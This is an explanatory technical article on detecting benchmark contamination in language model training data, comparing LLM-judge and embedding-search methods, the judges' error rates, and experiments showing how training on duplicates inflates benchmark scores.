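*When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) separates failures caused by clean comparison data that doesn't match the suspect data from failures caused by a test too weak to detect the contamination that is there. CDD can fail either way. Its fixed threshold assumes that clean items produce varied answers, which is a poor assumption for a multiple-choice question or a heavily post-trained model. If training hasn't made the model repeat an answer, more sampling doesn't make the test stronger. When Sela doubled the number of samples to 100 for the 410-million-parameter model at rank 8, CDD's accuracy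 stayed at 0.51.

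## Confirming a match and measuring what it does to scores

Researchers usually confirm a suspected duplicate by having a language model compare it with the benchmark item. To find out whether duplicates raised a model's score, they need to run training experiments.

### Search first, then judge

Yang and colleagues introduced the two-stage method in 2023 as the "LLM decontaminator":

1. Use an embedding search to pick the k closest training texts for each benchmark item.
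2. Show a strong language model each pair and ask whether the training text is a reworded version of the item.
3. Record the pair if the answer is "True".

The search makes the judge practical to run by reducing the number of pairs it evaluates. HumanEval's 164 tasks and CodeAlpaca's 20,000 examples form about 3.3 million pairs, but with k = 1 the judge evaluates only 164 of them.

The researchers tested the judge on the same rewritten items as the embedding searches. Its F1 scores imply that it raised no false alarms and caught about 275 of the 300 MMLU paraphrases and 290 of the 300 rewritten programs. The better embedding model for code caught 223 of those programs. But the English embedding model caught 197 of the 200 algebra and sociology paraphrases, while the judge caught about 181. For ordinary paraphrases, the judge's main advantage is rejecting false matches.

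They then searched public datasets:

| Training set | Benchmark | Items with a match | Share of benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack (4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 31 | 18.9% |
| StarCoder-Data (2.4 GB sample) | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeExercise-Python | HumanEval | 26 | 15.9% |
| CodeAlpaca | HumanEval | 21 | 12.8% |
| RedPajama (16 GB sample) | HumanEval | 14 | 8.5% |
| Evol-Instruct-Code | HumanEval | 13 | 7.9% |
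| MathInstruct | MATH | 769 | 15.4% |
| MATH training set | MATH | 79 | 1.6% |
| FLAN (chain-of-thought subset) | MMLU | 76 | 0.5% |
| WizardLM-Evol-Instruct | MMLU | 75 | 0.5% |

These counts don't show how much an n-gram filter would miss, because some matches are nearly exact copies. The paper's example from the Stack contains a HumanEval task word for word. Several of its examples from MathInstruct are MATH questions followed by a sentence such as "Let's write a Python program to solve it."

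### Two passes and six categories

Spiesberger and colleagues used a more detailed version of this method on the Olmo 3 data. In the first pass, the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, puts each pair in a category and gives its reasons and a confidence score:

| Category | Meaning | Duplicate? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The wording is nearly the same | Yes |
| Equivalent | The task is the same but the wording differs | Yes |
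| Subset | The benchmark item is a special case or a part of the training task | Yes |
| Superset | The training task solves only part of the benchmark item | No |
| Related (CodeForces only) | The two share a technique or an insight | No |
| Unrelated | The tasks are different | No |

One MBPP task, for example, is to check whether two lists share an element. A training exercise is to list all the shared elements, so the pair is a "subset".

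The second pass rechecks selected matches. The judge receives both problems and the reasoning from the first pass, with a warning that this reasoning may be wrong. The judge then decides whether the training problem provides significant insight needed for a major part of the benchmark problem.

Some labels are still debatable. In one CodeForces pair labelled "subset", the task in both problems is to count the pairs of positions in a list that satisfy the same divisibility rule. The training version allows a wider range of lists, but its lists have at most 100,000 numbers, while the benchmark's can have 500,000. A program fast enough for the training problem could be too slow for the benchmark.

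A duplicate question can also come with a wrong answer. In another CodeForces problem, Alice tries to eat as many cakes as possible and Bob tries to stop her. The training data has a close copy of the problem, but the program in its answer picks the best outcome for Alice even on Bob's turns.

### How accurate the judge is

To check the first pass, the researchers labelled pairs by hand and had the judge label each one ten times. They used 23 pairs per category from CodeForces and 20 from MBPP, except that MBPP had only one exact pair. The table shows how often the judge chose a category that counts as a duplicate.

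| Correct category | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 100% | 100% |
| Equivalent | 100% | 96.5% |
| Subset | 69.6% | 83.5% |
| Superset | 4.3% | 5.5% |
| Related | 0% | Not used |
| Unrelated | 0% | 4.5% |

The judge rarely missed a task that was the same as the benchmark's, but it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces subsets. It accepted at most 5.5% of any group of non-duplicates. The researchers conclude that their counts are more likely too low than too high.

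That is reasonable for MBPP, where the judge called 40% of the closest matches duplicates. Suppose it catches 90% of duplicates and wrongly accepts 5% of other pairs. The true share is then

(0.40 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.41

so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

The conclusion is less certain for CodeForces, because duplicates are much rarer there. The search produced about 234,000 pairs to judge, and the researchers confirmed 1,150 of them. If the judge wrongly accepted one pair in 400, about half of those 1,150 would be mistakes. A check with 46 related and unrelated pairs can't rule out an error rate that low. The second pass probably removes some mistakes, but the paper gives no separate error rate for it. Labelling a random sample of the accepted pairs by hand would directly measure what share of them are mistakes.

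NVIDIA's test in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives a better estimate of false alarms because it used many more non-duplicates. Its judge flagged one of roughly 10,000 unaltered questions from the same fields as the benchmarks. In NVIDIA's real training data, the judge marked about 3% of the shortlisted pairs as severe contamination. NVIDIA removed 20,671 samples, or 0.09% of the data. These samples matched 6% of the questions in the 30 benchmarks it checked.

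Xin compared a rule that relies mainly on a judge with simple similarity thresholds. On the held-out pairs, the judge rule had 98.1% precision and found 98.2% of the contaminated pairs that the search had proposed. No similarity threshold reached 90% on both measures. On the calibration pairs, the judge rule's precision was 95.5%, or 81.2% if every uncertain label counts as a mistake.

Xin also checked whether each rule removed the right training problems. This is a separate question, because a problem can be a false match for one benchmark item and a real match for another. Two reviewers therefore read every proposed match for 80 training problems:

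| Rule | Removed from the 80 | Confirmed mistakes | Removed from all 1.67 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of at least 0.80, or shared wording | 59 | 52 | 16,067 |
| Similarity of at least 0.90, or shared wording | 7 | 3 | 2,720 |
| Judge rule | 6 | 0 (one undecided) | 1,314 |

The judge rule clearly did better than the 0.80 threshold, but six removals are too few to show that it is safe. Even if a third of its removals were wrong, a sample of six would contain no mistakes about 9% of the time.

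### Replacing the judge with a smaller model

Running a large model on hundreds of thousands of pairs is expensive, so Spiesberger and colleagues trained two smaller open models on about 13,000 of the judge's labels each. They tested them on other labelled pairs, a quarter of which were duplicates:

| Classifier | Benchmark | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | CodeForces | 97.3% | 83.6% |
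| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MBPP | 97.7% | 89.3% |

These figures measure agreement with the judge, whose mistakes the classifiers may have learned. Precision would be lower in a real search. The CodeForces classifier wrongly flagged 3 of 384 non-duplicates, or 0.8%. If only 0.5% of pairs were duplicates, as in the CodeForces search, the same error rate would reduce its precision to about 35%. The classifier could still shorten the list of pairs for a stronger judge to check, but it would miss about one duplicate in six.

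### The judge's instructions

Spiesberger's team used three sets of instructions, each with a different definition of a duplicate. Under the MBPP instructions, two tasks are duplicates if they are the same or if solving the training task would trivially solve the benchmark task. Under the CodeForces instructions, they are duplicates if seeing the training problem could help with the benchmark problem, and the examples include a shared "key insight or trick". The second-pass instructions require significant insight into a major part of the problem.

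Here is how they would probably apply to the MATH question about three-digit multiples of 11. The training tasks are invented.

| Training task | MBPP instructions | CodeForces instructions | Second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the three-digit multiples of any given number | Duplicate | Duplicate | Duplicate |
| Find the largest three-digit multiple of 11 | Not a duplicate | Helpful, but in a category that doesn't count | Possibly a duplicate |
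| Count the three-digit prime numbers | Not a duplicate | Not a duplicate | Not a duplicate |

The shares of contaminated MBPP and CodeForces items are therefore not strictly comparable. The researchers don't report how much the count changes when the same pairs go through all three versions.

Factual questions raise a similar problem. One MMLU question asks what "nuclear family" means, and Yang and colleagues match it to a WizardLM exercise that asks for a definition of the term. An encyclopedia article with the same definition would reveal the answer just as well, but most people would call it ordinary study material.

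NVIDIA's judge rates severity and has separate categories for direct copies, paraphrases, leaked answers and leaked methods, so a report could count each kind.

### What the judge never sees

A judge can only confirm pairs that the search proposes. The recall of the whole method is therefore the search's recall multiplied by the judge's:

recall = share of duplicates proposed × share of those accepted

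Xin's 98.2% is only the second factor in overall recall, the judge's recall on the contaminated pairs that the search found. If the search had found half of all contaminated pairs, overall recall would be 49%, and a perfect judge would raise it only to 50%.

Developers can estimate the first factor by planting rewritten benchmark items in the training text and counting how many the search returns. This works best if the planted items include translations and versions with new stories as well as easy paraphrases.

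### Testing whether duplicates raised a score

A score increase after training on contaminated data is weak evidence that the contamination caused the increase. The reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 contains copies of about half of ZebraLogic. The model's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage, and Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused this. But the score had already risen from 18% to 28.4% in the previous stage, where they found no copies in the training data. Isolating the effect requires two training runs that differ only in whether the data contains copies of the benchmark items.

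The most extreme results come from Yang and colleagues, who trained models directly on reworded test sets, with 16 passes through the reworded questions for MMLU.

| Model | Benchmark | Original score | After training on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | MMLU | 45.3 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 54.8 | 89.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | GSM8K | 14.6 | 86.7 |
| Llama 2 13B | GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 |
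| CodeLlama 7B | HumanEval | 32.9 | 67.7 |
| CodeLlama 13B | HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 |

The MMLU paraphrases kept the original answer options. When the researchers reworded the options too, the 7B model scored 82.0. Training on Chinese translations of the questions alone raised its score on the English originals to 91.1. On MMLU and GSM8K, the original models had five worked examples in the prompt and the trained ones had none, but this difference probably favoured the original models.

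These results show that a model doesn't need the exact wording to benefit. They are weak evidence about accidental contamination, which rarely covers a whole benchmark or repeats it 16 times. They also can't show whether the models learned the answers to particular questions or became better at that type of question, because no test items were held out.

Spiesberger's team therefore trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of only half of each benchmark. They also tested it on a control, a different benchmark from a similar field. If the target score rises and the control score doesn't, the model has probably improved at the benchmark without becoming much better at the broader skill. The team calls this "shallow generalization".

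| Benchmark | Duplicates used | Before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Exact | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3, 27.7 |
| MuSR | Same logic, new story | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3, 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic | Exact | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1, 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic | Paraphrased | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1, 49.3 |
| MBPP | Exact | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3, 49.2 |
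| MBPP | New wording and code | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, 67.0 |

Contamination raised scores on the contaminated and clean halves of MuSR by almost the same amount, about 20 points. A developer who compared the two halves would have found almost no difference and might have concluded that the contamination was harmless. Comparing flagged items with unflagged ones can therefore badly underestimate the effect.

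Part of the MuSR gain may come from the reasoning that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for the duplicates. Claude scores 91.6% on MuSR, and the models trained on its reasoning for three epochs scored about 86% to 87%. When GPT-4.1 mini, which scores 84.0%, wrote the reasoning instead, the trained models scored 81% to 83%. Both sets of models scored slightly below the model that wrote their reasoning. Training on newly generated mysteries with reasoning from the same model would show how much of the gain depends on duplicates.

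The results for the other two benchmarks are less clear. Training on exact copies of MBPP tasks mostly helped with those same tasks, as memorisation would. Training on reworded copies also raised the score on HumanEval, the control, by 11.7 points, so the model may have become better at short Python tasks in general. Olmo 3 had already trained on many of the ZebraLogic puzzles in the "other half", so that half was not really unseen.

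All these runs used LoRA, and training the whole model could produce larger or smaller effects.

### Contamination at an estimated natural rate

The same team then tried to reproduce a realistic amount of contamination. They applied their MBPP estimate, four duplicates of each item per 10,000 training examples, to MuSR because the Olmo 3 data contains no MuSR duplicates that could confound the result.

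They trained three base models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples. In a second run, they replaced 500 of the examples with semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR items. In a third, they used 500 exact copies instead. The other 125 MuSR items had no duplicates. The table shows how many percentage points higher each contaminated model scored than the clean one after ten epochs.

| Model | Semantic duplicates: trained items | Semantic duplicates: held-out items | Exact copies: trained items | Exact copies: held-out items |
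|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | +16.9 | +11.4 | +23.0 | +0.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.2 | +9.9 | +38.8 | +6.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +15.3 | +11.4 | +37.7 | +11.7 |

Training on semantic duplicates raised held-out scores by 10 to 11 points in all three models, and each difference was statistically significant. The two Qwen models memorised the exact copies almost perfectly, scoring 99% and 100% on those items. Semantic duplicates raised scores on the trained items less than exact copies did, but most of that gain also appeared on the held-out items.

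The Olmo result is the weakest. After five epochs, the contaminated model had no advantage over the clean model on held-out items (56.5% against 57.4%). By the tenth, the contaminated model had risen to 62.4%, but the clean model had fallen to 51.0%. The contaminated model's final score is only 5 points above the clean model's score at epoch five. The clean versions of both Qwen models improved during training, so a decline in the clean model can't explain their results.

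On the control, a set of detective puzzles called TrueDetective, Olmo's score stayed flat and Qwen3-8B's rose modestly. However, Olmo scored close to chance. A model that is mostly guessing could get somewhat better at solving mysteries without its score changing much, so Olmo's flat score is weak evidence that its improvement was limited to MuSR.

The amount of contamination may also be unrealistically high. All 125 items had duplicates, which made up 5% of the training data, and the models trained on each duplicate ten times. The rate of four per 10,000 is uncertain. If the lower figure in the paper's appendix is right, the experiment used more than 1,000 times as many duplicates as is realistic.

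The significance tests compare scores on the same questions, so they don't account for differences between training runs. Repeating each run with different random seeds would show how large those differences are. The two Qwen models agree, which makes a chance result less likely.

### What a contamination report should state

A statement that developers "decontaminated" their data gives readers almost nothing to check. The table lists what a useful report should include, using Spiesberger and colleagues' CodeForces search as an example.

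| What to state | CodeForces example |
|---|---|
| Text compared, including sampling and chunk size | 1% of the pretraining data and all of the instruction data, in chunks of 50 to 2,048 tokens |
| Embedding model | llama-embed-nemotron-8B |
| Threshold or k | The 100 closest texts for each problem in each dataset |
| Judge and definition of a duplicate | Gemini 3 Flash, with the full instructions published |
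| Labelled sample | 23 pairs in each of six categories |
| Judge's error rates | Missed 30.4% of subsets; accepted 4.3% of supersets and no related or unrelated pairs |
| Control benchmark | None for CodeForces, because the team ran no training experiment on it |

The labelled sample should include pairs that the judge accepted in the real search, since those pairs determine the published count. The control should come from the same field as the benchmark, and the model should score well above chance on the control.

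Reports on simpler methods need the same detail. *K2-Horizon* gives its n-gram length and explains how the developers score the question, answer and any passage separately. It also states that they removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks whose results they report, so the data may not be clean for others.
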